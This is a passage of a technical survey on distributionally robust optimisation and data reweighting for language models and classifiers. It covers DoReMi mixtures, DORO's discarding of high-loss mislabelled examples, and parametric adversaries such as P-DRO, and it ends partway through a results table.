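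The same models also did better on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, where topic CVaR lowered perplexity by about 4 points. The training data contained no hotel reviews. Like restaurant reviews, they discuss service, but they mention rooms and locations instead of food.

Neither gain follows from the guarantee. The hotel reviews are not a subpopulation of the training text, and a test set made up entirely of Yelp reviews lies outside the uncertainty set because, at $\alpha=0.2$, the adversary can raise Yelp's share from 10% to at most 50%. Extra weight on reviews still helped in the experiment.

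Removing the topics reduces the method to CVaR over single sentences, which has perplexities above 80. Without the baseline, the model remained usable but became less robust as the share of Yelp fell, because newswire has higher entropy and received nearly all the weight. An imperfect choice of $\alpha$ had a smaller effect, raising perplexity by 2 to 3 points.

The improvement on Yelp was uneven. Topic CVaR gave higher probabilities to typical remarks about food and staff, while ERM did better on sentences about an accident or an address, which resemble news. The experiment also favoured topic CVaR, because the test text came from the part of the corpus that ERM inevitably gives little weight.

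### DoReMi

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used the same idea to decide how much text a large language model should see from each source. Their main corpus was the Pile, which has 22 sources, including Wikipedia, GitHub and film subtitles. The method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model in the ordinary way on the corpus's default proportions.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with Group DRO on its excess loss over the reference model.
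3. Average the source weights over all steps of the second run, and train a large model in the ordinary way on text sampled in those proportions.

Write $w_i$ for the weight of source $i$, $D_i$ for its texts and $N_i$ for its number of tokens. The second step solves

$$\min_\theta\max_w\sum_i w_i\cdot\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{x\in D_i}\big[\ell_\theta(x)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(x)\big].$$

The reference model serves the same purpose as the bigram baseline, and because it has the same size and design as the proxy, their losses are on a similar scale. Excess loss is high on text that the reference model has learned and the proxy has not, and low on text that is hard or easy for both models. No limit like $\alpha$ applies to $w$, so it can be any mixture of the sources.

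Xie and colleagues update the weights with the Group DRO rule, using a step size of 1. After each step they mix in 0.1% of a uniform distribution, which keeps every source's weight above zero. The update requires nonnegative losses, so they set each token's excess loss to zero if it is negative. This clipping departs from the objective. If the proxy is 1 nat worse than the reference on one token and 1 nat better on the next, the average excess loss is 0, but the clipped average is 0.5. A source can therefore gain weight because the two models disagree on individual tokens, even if the proxy is no worse on average.

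With reference and proxy models of 280 million parameters each, the first two steps took 8% of the computation needed to train the final 8-billion-parameter model. On five tasks, mostly question answering, the final model averaged 26.6% accuracy, compared with 20.0% for a model of the same size trained on the default proportions, a gain of 6.5 points before rounding. It matched the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000.

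Perplexity improved on all 22 sources, including the 13 whose weights had decreased. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of text that is very predictable or close to random, while extra text of medium difficulty also helps it on other sources. On a second corpus with only eight sources, the first round did not improve accuracy over equal weights. A second round, with a reference model trained on the first round's mixture, matched the accuracy of weights that other researchers had tuned on the evaluation tasks.

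An ablation with models of 280 million parameters shows that the baseline matters by replacing the excess loss with one of its two parts. The proxy's loss alone favours the hardest sources, and the reference model's negative loss alone favours the easiest. The losses in the table are averages per token.

| How the weights were chosen | Loss on the worst source | Average over sources | Sources improved |
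|---|---|---|---|
| Default proportions | 2.39 | 2.32 | – |
| Excess loss | 2.19 | 2.13 | 22 of 22 |
| Hardest sources only | 2.66 | 2.62 | 0 of 22 |
| Easiest sources only | 4.27 | 4.18 | 0 of 22 |

Training that prioritized the highest loss thus increased the highest loss. The ablation on Yelp and newswire had the same result, but this corpus has many more sources.

### A mixture instead of a robust model

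The proxy model, which DRO trained directly, was often worse than an ordinary model of the same size. At 280 million parameters, it did better on 19 of the 22 sources, but at 510 million, 760 million and 1 billion parameters, it did worse on all of them. DRO is meant to reduce the loss on the worst source, yet that loss was 2.11 for the 1-billion-parameter proxy, compared with 1.94 for the ordinary model. Xie and colleagues suspect the cause is that the proxy weights the losses on evenly sampled text, whereas the final model samples text in the new proportions.

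They discard the proxy and keep only its mixture weights. Their stated aim is to improve the data, not to produce a robust model. Even the weights from the 1-billion-parameter proxy were useful, because an ordinary model of the same size trained with them reached the baseline accuracy in less than half the steps. But the final model is trained in the ordinary way on a fixed mixture, so the DRO bound does not apply to it. The counterexample from Sagawa and colleagues shows that there may be no fixed mixture that would lead a neural network to the robust solution.

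The mixture also depends on the proxy.

| | Default | 280-million proxy | 1-billion proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 11.2% | 60.6% | 12.0% |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 12.5% | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| PubMed Abstracts | 8.5% | 1.1% | 14.6% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| ArXiv | 10.5% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Accuracy of the 8-billion model | 20.0% | 26.6% | 22.4% |

Both learned mixtures beat the default on every source, but their weights differ by a factor of five for Pile-CC and a factor of thirteen for medical abstracts. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that several mixtures may be locally optimal. The weights also moved quickly during the first 50,000 steps and then settled, so averaging them over a shorter run would give a different mixture. A single set of weights is therefore not a reliable guide to which sources a model learns poorly.

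### Comparisons with equal weights

The Pile's default proportions are a weak point of comparison, since its makers chose them by judgement. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared equal weights for all sources, which need no extra training runs, with DoReMi and four other ways of choosing a mixture. They trained models of 160 million parameters on six combinations of two, three or seven sources. DoReMi's average perplexity was 0.2 to 0.4 points lower than that of equal weights on three combinations, and 0.7, 5.3 and 6.9 points higher on the other three. None of the other four methods beat equal weights on all six combinations either.

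DoReMi is designed to lower the worst excess loss, but this comparison measures the average over sources, so it does not show whether DoReMi protects the worst source. It does show that pursuing that aim can raise average perplexity, which went from 36.0 to 41.3 on GitHub code and C4 web text.

Chen, Hu and colleagues also offer an explanation. They show that several mixing methods behave as if the loss $L_i$ on source $i$ changed from one round of training to the next by

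$$L_i^{t+1}=L_i^t-b\sum_j A_{ij}w_j,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the effect on source $i$ of training on source $j$, and $b$ sets the scale. DoReMi's update corresponds to setting $A_{ij}$ to zero whenever $i$ and $j$ differ, as if text from one source never helped or hurt predictions on another. Yet such transfer is what Xie and colleagues think lies behind their gains on the Pile. *Aioli*'s own method estimates the full table of effects during training. It beat equal weights on all six combinations, though by only 0.27 points on average.

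*TANDEM* (2026) gives a reason why equal weights are so hard to beat. When there is enough text for the model to see each document only once, loss on training text is about the same as loss on new text, so training with equal weights already minimises the sum of the losses on all sources. Other weights can help when some sources are small or when fine-tuning repeats the same data, because the model then fits the training text better than new text. A developer who cares about the worst source rather than the sum may still have reason to choose unequal weights.

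How to divide the corpus is a separate choice from how to weight the parts. Peng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Topic Models are Data Mixers for Pre-training Language Models*, divided one corpus by its seven sources and also by twelve topics, which they found by clustering documents and having a language model name the clusters. They did not test DoReMi, but two other weighting methods did better with topics than with sources. Average accuracy on nine tasks rose from 43.9% to 44.4% for one method and from 43.8% to 44.7% for the other. Raising the shares of science, relationships and health by hand gave 45.2%, but this mixture had an advantage because those three topics had helped most in a separate experiment scored on the same nine tasks.

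### How developers choose mixtures now

DoReMi has been more influential as a baseline than as a method to adopt. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) places it among the early methods whose results transfer poorly, because developers must rerun the whole procedure whenever they change the model, the training settings or the list of sources. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) still calls it a principled baseline but notes that its weights may settle only after a pass over much of the corpus.

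According to the survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues, sampling each source in proportion to its size remains a common default in large-scale training. Multilingual models often use temperature sampling, which raises each share to the power $1/T$ and rescales. The survey lists a temperature of 3.33 for mT5 and XLM-R. With two languages at 90% and 10%, that temperature raises the smaller language's share to 34%. Other developers adjust the shares by hand. Peng and colleagues mention that the developers of Llama 3.1 reduced the share of arts and entertainment. They add that companies and research institutions rarely publish their mixing strategies.

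Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the method behind Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They train many small models on different fixed mixtures, at least $3(m+1)$ of them for $m$ parts of the corpus, or 75 for 24 topics. Each has 30 million parameters. For every one of 52 tasks, they then fit a formula that predicts the loss on correct answers from the mixture:

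$$\hat f_i(w)=c_i+\exp(A_i^\top w).$$

The final mixture minimises the average predicted loss plus 0.05 times the KL divergence from the natural proportions, with a cap on how often training may repeat any text. If code is 5% of a corpus as large as the training run, a cap of four repetitions limits it to 20% of the mixture. Leaving out the KL term gave better predicted losses but worse real ones, because the predictions from small models contain errors that the optimisation exploits.

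*Olmix* does not use DoReMi because an earlier analysis had found faults in how such methods update their weights, and because many runs with fixed mixtures are simpler to carry out than one run with changing weights. The more important difference for robustness is that Olmo 3's mixture is optimised for the average over chosen tasks, while DRO optimises for the worst case over sources. However, the same kind of solver could also minimise the worst predicted loss, after subtracting a baseline for each task, because each fitted formula is convex in $w$ and so is their maximum.

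Tuning on tasks also requires choosing the tasks. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats and looked for the best mixture for two common tests. The mixture for MMLU, a set of exam questions, had much more science and academic writing. The mixture for HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, had more hobbies, fashion and tutorials. A compromise between the two mixtures raised average accuracy on nine tasks from 51.6% to 54.6%. DRO over sources requires choosing the sources instead of the tasks.

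### Changes that topics cannot express

An uncertainty set built from topics protects only against changes in the proportions of those topics. If forum posts make up at most 15% of each topic, no mixture of the topics can exceed that share, so a test set made up entirely of forum posts falls outside the uncertainty set. The same limit applies to the dialect that a classifier had only partly separated from other comments.

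Results from Wettig and colleagues suggest that this worry is realistic for groups found by clustering. They divided web pages into 24 clusters by their embeddings and compared the clusters with their own topic and format categories on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The clusters scored 0.46 against topics and 0.13 against formats, and 576 finer clusters scored almost the same. A developer who expects more tutorials or more forum posts needs groups defined by format. Crossing topics with formats produces 576 groups, too many to weight one by one, so Wettig and colleagues chose topic weights and format weights separately and multiplied them.

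Averages can also hide failures within a topic. Suppose 5% of the sentences in a topic have an excess loss of 2 nats and the rest have none. The topic's average excess loss is 0.1 nats, so the adversary will give the topic little weight as long as any other topic has a higher average, even if the high-loss sentences all come from the same group of writers.

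## How worst-case weights collect on mislabelled and broken examples

If the adversary can weight each text separately, it can upweight a small group of writers with high losses even when their topic's average loss is low. But it can also upweight mislabelled and garbled texts, which often have high losses too. Suppose a toxicity classifier has the losses below on 1,000 comments. The last three columns give the share of the total weight that each kind of comment gets under ERM, CVaR at 5%, and the exponential weights of a KL penalty with temperature 1.

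| Comments | Number | Loss on each | ERM | CVaR | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | 20 | 4 | 2% | 40% | 47% |
| Rare group | 50 | 1.5 | 5% | 60% | 10% |
| Ordinary | 930 | 0.1 | 93% | 0% | 44% |

The worst 5% consists of all 20 mislabelled comments and 30 from the rare group. In general, if a share $\varepsilon$ of the data is wrong and has the highest losses, CVaR gives it $\varepsilon/\alpha$ of the weight, up to 1. At $\alpha=0.02$ the model would train only on wrong labels. Under the exponential weights, one mislabelled comment counts about 12 times as much as one from the rare group, so the 20 mislabelled comments together get nearly five times the weight of the 50 rare-group comments.

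A loss of 4 means that the model gives the recorded label a probability of under 2%, which is sensible when the label is wrong. To reduce the loss to 1.5, the model has to raise that probability to 22%, either by memorising the 20 comments or by lowering its confidence on every comment like them. Lowering its confidence raises the loss on a similar comment with a correct label from 0.02 to 0.25.

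### Wrong labels in real datasets

A label error rate of 2% is ordinary. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) cite estimates that 1–5% of the labels in common benchmarks are wrong, and as many as 20% in some. In one set of tweets, crowdworkers' majority vote on part of speech differed from the experts' answer for 20.5% of the words and symbols.

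Checking a label doesn't always settle whether it is right. Chong and colleagues had five crowdworkers judge each of 1,310 film reviews that an earlier error detector had flagged. At least three of the five confirmed the original label for 769 reviews (59%) and agreed on a different one for 183 (14%). The other 358 had no majority. An earlier check of the same reviews, with weaker safeguards against careless workers, had confirmed only 585 of the labels.

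Unlabelled corpora contain broken text, such as leftover page markup, wrongly decoded characters and sentences cut off halfway. An error rate for these corpora is hard to define, because a language model can predict a parts list or a record of chess moves as poorly as it predicts broken text, even when the text is what its writer intended.

High loss helps find wrong labels. Chong and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on each task, then ranked examples outside its training data by their loss. This ranking improved precision by 15 to 28 percentage points over earlier detectors. But how well it works depends on the kind of error. When they replaced labels in the tweets at random, the wrong labels had distinctly high losses. When they used real annotator mistakes, the losses were widely spread and overlapped with those of correct labels. Verified errors in the film reviews showed the same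 overlap.

People tend to mislabel ambiguous texts and to repeat the same mistakes, so a model can learn the mistakes as if they were part of the task. In the tweet experiment, accuracy on clean test labels stayed high with up to 20% random errors but fell steadily as the share of human errors grew.

A human labelling error with a moderate loss attracts less weight under DRO than in the worked case, but a method that removes only the examples with the highest losses will miss it. DRO also has to work with training losses, which are low even on wrong labels once a network has memorised its training data.

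### Discarding the highest losses first

Zhai and colleagues designed DORO, short for distributional and outlier robust optimisation, to keep the worst case off such examples. They assume that the training data follow

$$p_{\text{train}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,\tilde p,$$

where $p$ is the clean distribution, $\tilde p$ may be anything at all, and $\varepsilon$ is below one half. DORO first removes a share $\varepsilon$ of the data in the way that makes the worst-case loss smallest, and only then lets the adversary choose from what remains. The best removal takes out the examples with the highest losses. For each batch of training data, the algorithm therefore does the following:

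1. Compute the loss of every example and sort the examples by loss.
2. Leave out the share $\varepsilon$ with the highest losses.
3. Compute the CVaR or chi-squared worst case over the rest.
4. Take one gradient step to lower it.

On CivilComments, Zhai and colleagues used batches of 128 comments with $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.1$ for CVaR, so the algorithm drops the comment with the highest loss in each batch and trains on roughly the next 13. It chooses again in every batch, so no comment is permanently excluded, but the choice is crude. If 1% of comments are mislabelled and always have the highest losses, 28% of batches contain no mislabelled comments and drop a correctly labelled one, while 37% contain two or more and train on at least one of them.

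The theory bounds how much worse DORO's model can be than the best one on clean data. Suppose the average of $\ell_\theta^{2k}$ under $p$ is at most $\sigma^{2k}$, which limits how heavy the tail of the losses can be. The model's CVaR on clean data then exceeds the lowest possible value by at most a constant times $\sigma\varepsilon^{1-1/(2k)}$. For the chi-squared worst case, the excess is at most a constant times $\sigma\varepsilon^{1/2-1/(2k)}$, provided $k>1$. With $k=2$, cutting the noise level $\varepsilon$ from 4% to 1% divides the CVaR bound by 2.8 but the chi-squared bound by only 1.4. Zhai and colleagues prove that no method using only $p_{\text{train}}$ can improve on these rates.

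They also bound the loss of the worst group when every group makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the clean data:

$$\max_g\,\mathbb E_{P_g}[\ell_\theta]\;\le\;\max\left\{3\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon},\;\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}\right\}.$$

Here $\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon}$ is the worst-case loss after the removal, and $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the average squared loss. For the 1,000 comments, the right-hand side is at least 4.5, although the rare group's loss is 1.5. Ordinary CVaR on the uncleaned data gives a valid bound of 2.5. The argument for DORO therefore depends on which examples the model trains on, and the bound adds little to it.

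Zhai and colleagues tested their diagnosis on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants used to predict who will reoffend within two years. On the 5,049 training rows, CVaR and chi-squared DRO were less accurate than ERM, both on average and on the worst of four groups defined by race and sex. Their accuracy also fluctuated sharply during training, while their losses fell steadily. The researchers then trained a model with ERM, deleted the 200 rows with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had deleted 1,000. On the remaining 4,049 rows, both DRO methods became accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the labels in this reduced set hurt ERM slightly and both DRO methods badly.

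The flipping test is the stronger evidence because the labels it flipped were certainly wrong. The deletion test removed a fifth of the data because it was hard to predict, and some of those defendants' records were probably correct.

On CivilComments, with the 16 overlapping groups, the results were as follows. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over five runs.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
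|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.0 ± 0.2% | 64.6 ± 2.5% |
| CVaR | 89.1 ± 0.8% | 63.9 ± 4.4% |
| CVaR with DORO | 90.5 ± 0.7% | 68.0 ± 2.1% |
| Chi-squared | 90.1 ± 0.9% | 65.6 ± 1.5% |
| Chi-squared with DORO | 90.1 ± 1.1% | 67.2 ± 2.5% |

With DORO discarding 1% of each batch, CVaR went from slightly worse than ERM on the worst group to 3.4 points better. The intervals overlap, and DORO had one more setting to tune, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Zhai and colleagues also used group labels on the validation data to choose which version of each model to keep, which a developer who uses CVaR for lack of group labels could not do. Zhai, DORO's first author, later concluded in *Contextures* (2025) that reweighting samples usually does not work as expected when the data distribution changes.

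### Rare or wrong

The worked case shows the downside of discarding comments. The table gives the weights that CVaR at 5% assigns after DORO has removed different shares of the 1,000 comments.

| Discarded | Mislabelled | Rare group | Ordinary | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 60% | 0% | 2.50 |
| 1% | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2.01 |
| 2% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.50 |
| 4% | 0% | 63% | 37% | 0.98 |
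| 7% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.10 |

Discarding 2% gives the ideal result, because the rare group becomes the worst slice and gets all the weight. Discarding 7% removes the group entirely, so the method's worst-case loss is 0.10 while the group's actual loss is still 1.5. Zhai and colleagues saw a similar pattern with photographs of faces, where worst-group accuracy rose and then fell as they discarded more.

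Even discarding the right amount works only if the mislabelled comments have the highest losses. If the two losses were swapped, so that the rare group had a loss of 4 and the mislabelled comments 1.5, CVaR without discarding would put all its weight on the rare group. Discarding 2% would remove 20 comments from that group and no mislabelled ones, and the mislabelled comments would then get 39% of the weight. Such cases are plausible because Chong and colleagues found an overlap between human errors and clean text.

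The proof that no method can beat DORO's rates relies on the same ambiguity. Suppose model A has a loss of 0 on 98% of comments and 4 on the remaining 2%, while model B has a loss of 0.8 on every comment. If the 2% are genuine comments, CVaR at 5% is 1.6 for A and 0.8 for B, so B is better. If they are errors, CVaR on the clean comments is 0 for A and 0.8 for B, so A is better. The training data and losses are the same in both cases, so whichever model a method picks will have a CVaR 0.8 higher than the other model's in one of them.

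Only information other than the loss can resolve this. The most direct way to get it is to have a person read the comments with the highest losses. In the worked case, checking 70 comments would turn up all 20 errors, and the other 50 could stay in the training set. Most of the film review labels that the earlier detector had flagged were correct, so deleting every flagged review would have removed more good data than bad.

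A reference model helps partly. If it has also failed to fit the wrong labels, its loss on them is about 4 as well, so their excess loss is near zero and the adversary gives them little weight. But a rare group that the reference model predicts badly has a low excess loss for the same reason. *Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training* uses a method called ADAPT, which weights texts by similarity instead of loss. According to *DataFlex* (2026), a framework for this kind of training, ADAPT compares each training sample's embedding with a set of validation examples. Garbled text should score low, but so would a dialect that the validation set lacks. A comment with a wrong label could still score high if the comparison uses only its words.

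Filtering out unusual inputs seems to make little difference to worst-group accuracy on CivilComments. In *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) removed comments with atypical features, regardless of their labels, before running Group DRO. Worst-group accuracy was 45.3% with the filter and 45.6% without it.

### Cases where high losses still help

The same study shows that CVaR can help even when some labels are wrong. Chen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on counts of short word sequences in the CivilComments data, so their accuracies are far below those of BERT. Accuracy on the worst of the 16 groups was 2.2% with ERM, 23.0% with CVaR and 24.7% with chi-squared DRO. Wrong labels were presumably as common as in the DORO experiment, which used the same dataset. But ERM's average accuracy of 89.1% suggests that it called nearly every comment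 non-toxic. The highest losses would then have come mostly from toxic comments that it missed, with only a small minority from wrong labels. As a model improves, wrong labels are likely to account for a larger share of its remaining high losses.

An experiment with deliberately added label noise also favoured high-loss training. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) trained groups of five image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The first classifier learned only from the half of each batch with the highest losses, the next three from increasingly large shares, and the fifth from the whole batch. With 20% of the labels replaced at random, the first was 85.4% accurate on clean test images and the fifth 83.8%. The researchers also used disagreement among the five to recognise images from other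 datasets. This worked better than in a version that raised the weights of randomly chosen examples, scoring 88.9 against 83.8 on photographs of house numbers, where guessing gives 50.

Wang and colleagues explain that wrong labels produce erratic losses, so the same mislabelled images are unlikely to dominate the selection from one pass to the next, whereas a minority group has consistently high losses. The tweet experiment is hard to reconcile with this, because randomly mislabelled tweets had distinctly higher losses than correctly labelled ones, so the selection should pick them often. A simpler explanation is that the reweighting is mild. Training on the top half of the losses at most doubles an example's weight, so the wrong labels can rise from 20% of the total weight to no more than 40%. CVaR at 5% can multiply an example's weight by twenty, so the wrong labels could receive all of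 the weight. Wang and colleagues measured average accuracy and the detection of foreign images, so their results don't show whether any minority group did better.

### Capping or reversing the weights

A developer can limit how much a high loss counts instead of discarding examples. Kumar, Majmundar and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use the exponential weights of KL-based DRO but cap them. They object that DORO wastes data because it is designed for a malicious attacker, whereas their method mainly targets outliers from noise in data collection. BERT trained with their method scored 1.94% higher on the GLUE language tasks. This gain in average performance doesn't show that any group was better protected.

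The opposite strategy replaces the adversary with a helper. Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels*, minimise the loss over the same kind of f-divergence ball:

$$\min_\theta\;\min_{D_f(q\|p)\le\delta}\;\mathbb E_q[\ell_\theta].$$

With a KL ball, the weights are proportional to $\exp(-\ell_i/\tau)$, so training gradually ignores the examples that fit worst. The comparison below uses the 1,000 comments at temperature 1, and the cap treats any loss above 1.5 as 1.5.

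| Weights | Mislabelled | Rare group | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (ERM) | 2% | 5% | 93% |
| Exponential | 47% | 10% | 44% |
| Exponential with cap | 7% | 17% | 77% |
| Reversed exponential | 0.04% | 1.3% | 98.7% |

The cap works well here because it is set exactly at the rare group's loss, which a developer would not know in advance. Reversing the weights removes nearly all the weight on mislabelled examples, but it also removes three quarters of the rare group's weight.

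Birrell and Ebrahimi prove that their method recovers the true labels exactly if the error rate is the same for every input, the true label remains the most common one, and the radius matches the error rate. For a KL ball and 2% errors, that radius is $\log(1/0.98)\approx0.02$ nats, the distance that results from deleting 2% of the data. The proof also assumes that some model in the class predicts every true label with certainty. Such a model has no loss on correctly labelled examples, even those from rare groups. A real classifier that has not yet learned a dialect can have high loss on correctly labelled examples of it, so loss alone may not distinguish them from mislabelled ones.

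### Loss-based weights in pretraining

Some recent methods for pretraining language models give more weight to samples with high losses, while others give them less. *Dynamic Loss-Based Sample Reweighting for Improved Large Language Model Pretraining* (Sow, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2025) adjusts each sample's weight during training according to its current loss. *DataFlex* describes this method as giving larger weights to samples with higher losses, and credits it with faster convergence and better overall performance.

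This need not conflict with DORO's findings, because reducing the weight on easy text shifts the weights much less than training on the worst case does. If the 930 ordinary comments in the worked case counted half as much, the rare group's share of the weight would rise from 5% to 9.3%, and the mislabelled comments' share from 2% to 3.7%. CVaR at 5% gives the mislabelled comments 40% of the weight.

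The right direction for reweighting may also change during training. *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training* (2023) scores each sample by its self-influence, a measure of how much training on a sample changes the model's loss on it. Early in training, a high score suggests that the model has something to learn from the sample, so the method uses exponential weights that favour high scores. Later, a high score often indicates noise, so the method reverses the sign of the temperature to give high-scoring samples less weight.

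Starting early in training, *Beyond Data Schedule* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lowers the weight of high-loss domains rather than single high-loss samples. After a warm-up period, each domain's weight is inversely proportional to the square root of its average loss, while the share of text from each domain stays fixed. In a mixture with seven parts general text to one part mathematics, each mathematics token counted about 2.3 times as much as a general one, which by the square-root rule means the general text had roughly five times the loss.

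They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 240 billion tokens of general text, mathematics and code. Compared with equal weights, their rule raised scores on all five benchmarks, by 7.8 points on average. Accuracy rose by 17.1 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 0.8 points on MMLU, which mostly tests general knowledge, so performance did not fall in the domain that lost weight. Each figure comes from a single run.

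Li and colleagues derive the square root from a simple model in which high loss comes from randomly flipped labels. These labels make the gradients noisier, and a smaller weight compensates for the noise. The derivation does not cover a domain whose loss is high because the model being trained has seen too little of it, but the rule lowers that domain's weight too.

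## Restricting which reweightings the adversary may choose

DORO uses only each example's loss, so it cannot distinguish a rare comment from a mislabelled one. Another remedy is to keep every example but require the adversary to compute all the weights with a model that takes the text and its label as input, rather than choose each weight freely. A small model can raise the weight of every comment in a dialect, or of every comment with a certain word, but not of an arbitrary list of comments that have nothing in common.

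In the earlier example of 1,000 comments, 20 mislabelled ones have a loss of 4, 50 from a rare group have a loss of 1.5, and 930 ordinary ones have a loss of 0.1. CVaR at 5% gave the mislabelled comments 40% of the weight. Now suppose that the errors occur at random among the ordinary comments, and that the adversary's model can only distinguish the rare group from the rest. The adversary must then give every mislabelled and ordinary comment the same weight, and the average loss of these comments is only 0.18. It therefore puts all its weight on the rare group, and the worst-case loss is 1.5. DORO reaches the same weights only if the developer guesses the right share of comments to discard.

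*Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020) uses an early version of this idea, in which a learned adversary looks for "computationally-identifiable" regions of high loss. The adversary's complexity determines how fine these regions can be. In one experiment, the weights clustered near 1 and near 4, so the adversary had in effect formed a group that was not specified in advance.

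### A language model as the adversary

Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use a language model as the adversary and call the method P-DRO, for parametric DRO. The language model, with parameters $\psi$, gives a probability $q_\psi(x,y)$ to each labelled text. It reads the label as an extra symbol before the first word. The uncertainty set contains the distributions that this model can represent within a KL radius $\kappa$ of the training distribution:

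$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\psi:\;\mathrm{KL}(q_\psi\|p)\le\kappa}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim q_\psi}\big[\ell_\theta(x,y)\big].$$

P-DRO trains the classifier only on real examples and uses a language model, the adversary, to weight them, because a badly trained model that wrote new examples would produce nonsense or wrong labels. The weight should be $q_\psi(x,y)/p(x,y)$. Since the data distribution $p$ is unknown, Michel and colleagues replace it with $q_{\psi_0}$, the same language model fitted to the training data. If the adversary gives a review three times its probability under $q_{\psi_0}$, that review gets a weight of 3. The adversary starts at $\psi_0$, so all weights start at 1 and the first step is ordinary ERM.

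Keeping a language model inside a KL ball is hard, so P-DRO replaces the constraint with a KL penalty at a fixed temperature $\tau$. An unrestricted adversary would maximise the penalised loss by choosing the distribution derived earlier, $q^*\propto p\,e^{\ell_\theta/\tau}$. Training the adversary $q_\psi$ to maximise this loss is therefore equivalent to minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q_\psi\|q^*)$, apart from the error introduced by approximating $p$ with $q_{\psi_0}$.

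This divergence is an average over texts from the changing language model, which makes its gradients very noisy. P-DRO minimises the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q^*\|q_\psi)$, which is an average over the training data. The adversary's loss becomes

$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}=-\frac1Z\,\mathbb E_p\big[e^{\ell_\theta(x,y)/\tau}\log q_\psi(x,y)\big],\qquad Z=\mathbb E_p\big[e^{\ell_\theta(x,y)/\tau}\big],$$

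with $Z$ estimated from the last few batches. This is ordinary language-model training, except that texts on which the classifier does badly count for more.

The language model is thus trained to approximate the worst-case distribution in the plain KL ball, and any protection against wrong labels has to come from the approximation being inexact. Raising the probability of one review also raises that of similar reviews, so the extra weight is spread across them instead of falling on a single review. If the language model memorised the training set and matched every weight, P-DRO would be equivalent to the KL method.

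The reversal is crude because the two divergences can have different minima when no $\psi$ reproduces $q^*$. It helped in a test on artificial data with two groups in a ratio of 1 to 50. The original game reached a worst-group accuracy of 49.9% without a KL limit, no better than ERM, and 58.4% with one (standard deviation 9.3 points over ten runs). The revised loss reached 64.3% (standard deviation 1.3 points).

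### A classifier that outputs the ratio

P-DRO needs a language model only to compute a ratio of two probabilities. In their 2022 paper, Michel and colleagues let a second network output the ratio directly, and call the result RP-DRO. The network reads a labelled text and returns a single score $f_\psi(x,y)$. In a batch of $n$ examples with scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$, the weights are

$$\tilde r_i=\frac{\exp(s_i)}{\exp(s_1)+\dots+\exp(s_n)}.$$

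If four examples have scores of 0, 0, 0 and 2, the last one gets 71% of the weight. Dividing by the sum over the batch keeps the total weight fixed without scoring the whole training set at each step. The classifier and the adversary share one objective, which the classifier lowers and the adversary raises:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\tilde r_i\,\ell_\theta(x_i,y_i)\;-\;\tau\sum_{i=1}^n\tilde r_i\log\tilde r_i.$$

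The second term is the KL penalty. Both networks simultaneously take one gradient step per batch. If the adversary could choose each score freely and were trained to its optimum, $f_\psi$ would equal $\ell_\theta/\tau$ plus a constant, and the weights would be the same exponential weights as in the KL method. RP-DRO differs from the KL method only in what the second network can represent and in how close training brings it to the optimum.

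The method requires training a second network alongside the first. Each example's weight also depends on the other examples in its batch. With a batch size of one, the weight is always 1 and the method reduces to ERM.

### Film reviews and tweets

Both papers use a film-review task called BiasedSST. Michel and colleagues took the SST-2 sentences and put "so ," in front of 95% of the negative ones and 5% of the positive ones. The phrase does not change the sentiment, but a classifier can do well on average by treating it as a sign of a negative review. The sentences form four groups, by label and by whether they begin with "so ,". Positive reviews with the phrase make up about 2.5% of the training data. The RP-DRO paper describes the phrase as tied to positive reviews, but its examples fit the original construction, which ties it to negative ones.

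FDCL18 is a more realistic test, with about 100,000 tweets labelled normal (54%), abusive (27%), spam (14%) or hateful (5%). Earlier work had found that toxicity labels correlate with features of minority dialects, and that classifiers amplify the correlation. A dialect classifier sorted the tweets into four varieties of English, and combining these with the four labels gives 16 groups. The evaluation merged groups with fewer than 100 test tweets.

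The table shows averages over five runs. The classifier was a small recurrent network for the reviews and BERT for the tweets. Only Group DRO used group labels in training or in choosing which version of the model to keep.

| Method | BiasedSST, worst group | BiasedSST, average | FDCL18, worst group | FDCL18, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.2% | 95.1% | 19.6% | 81.6% |
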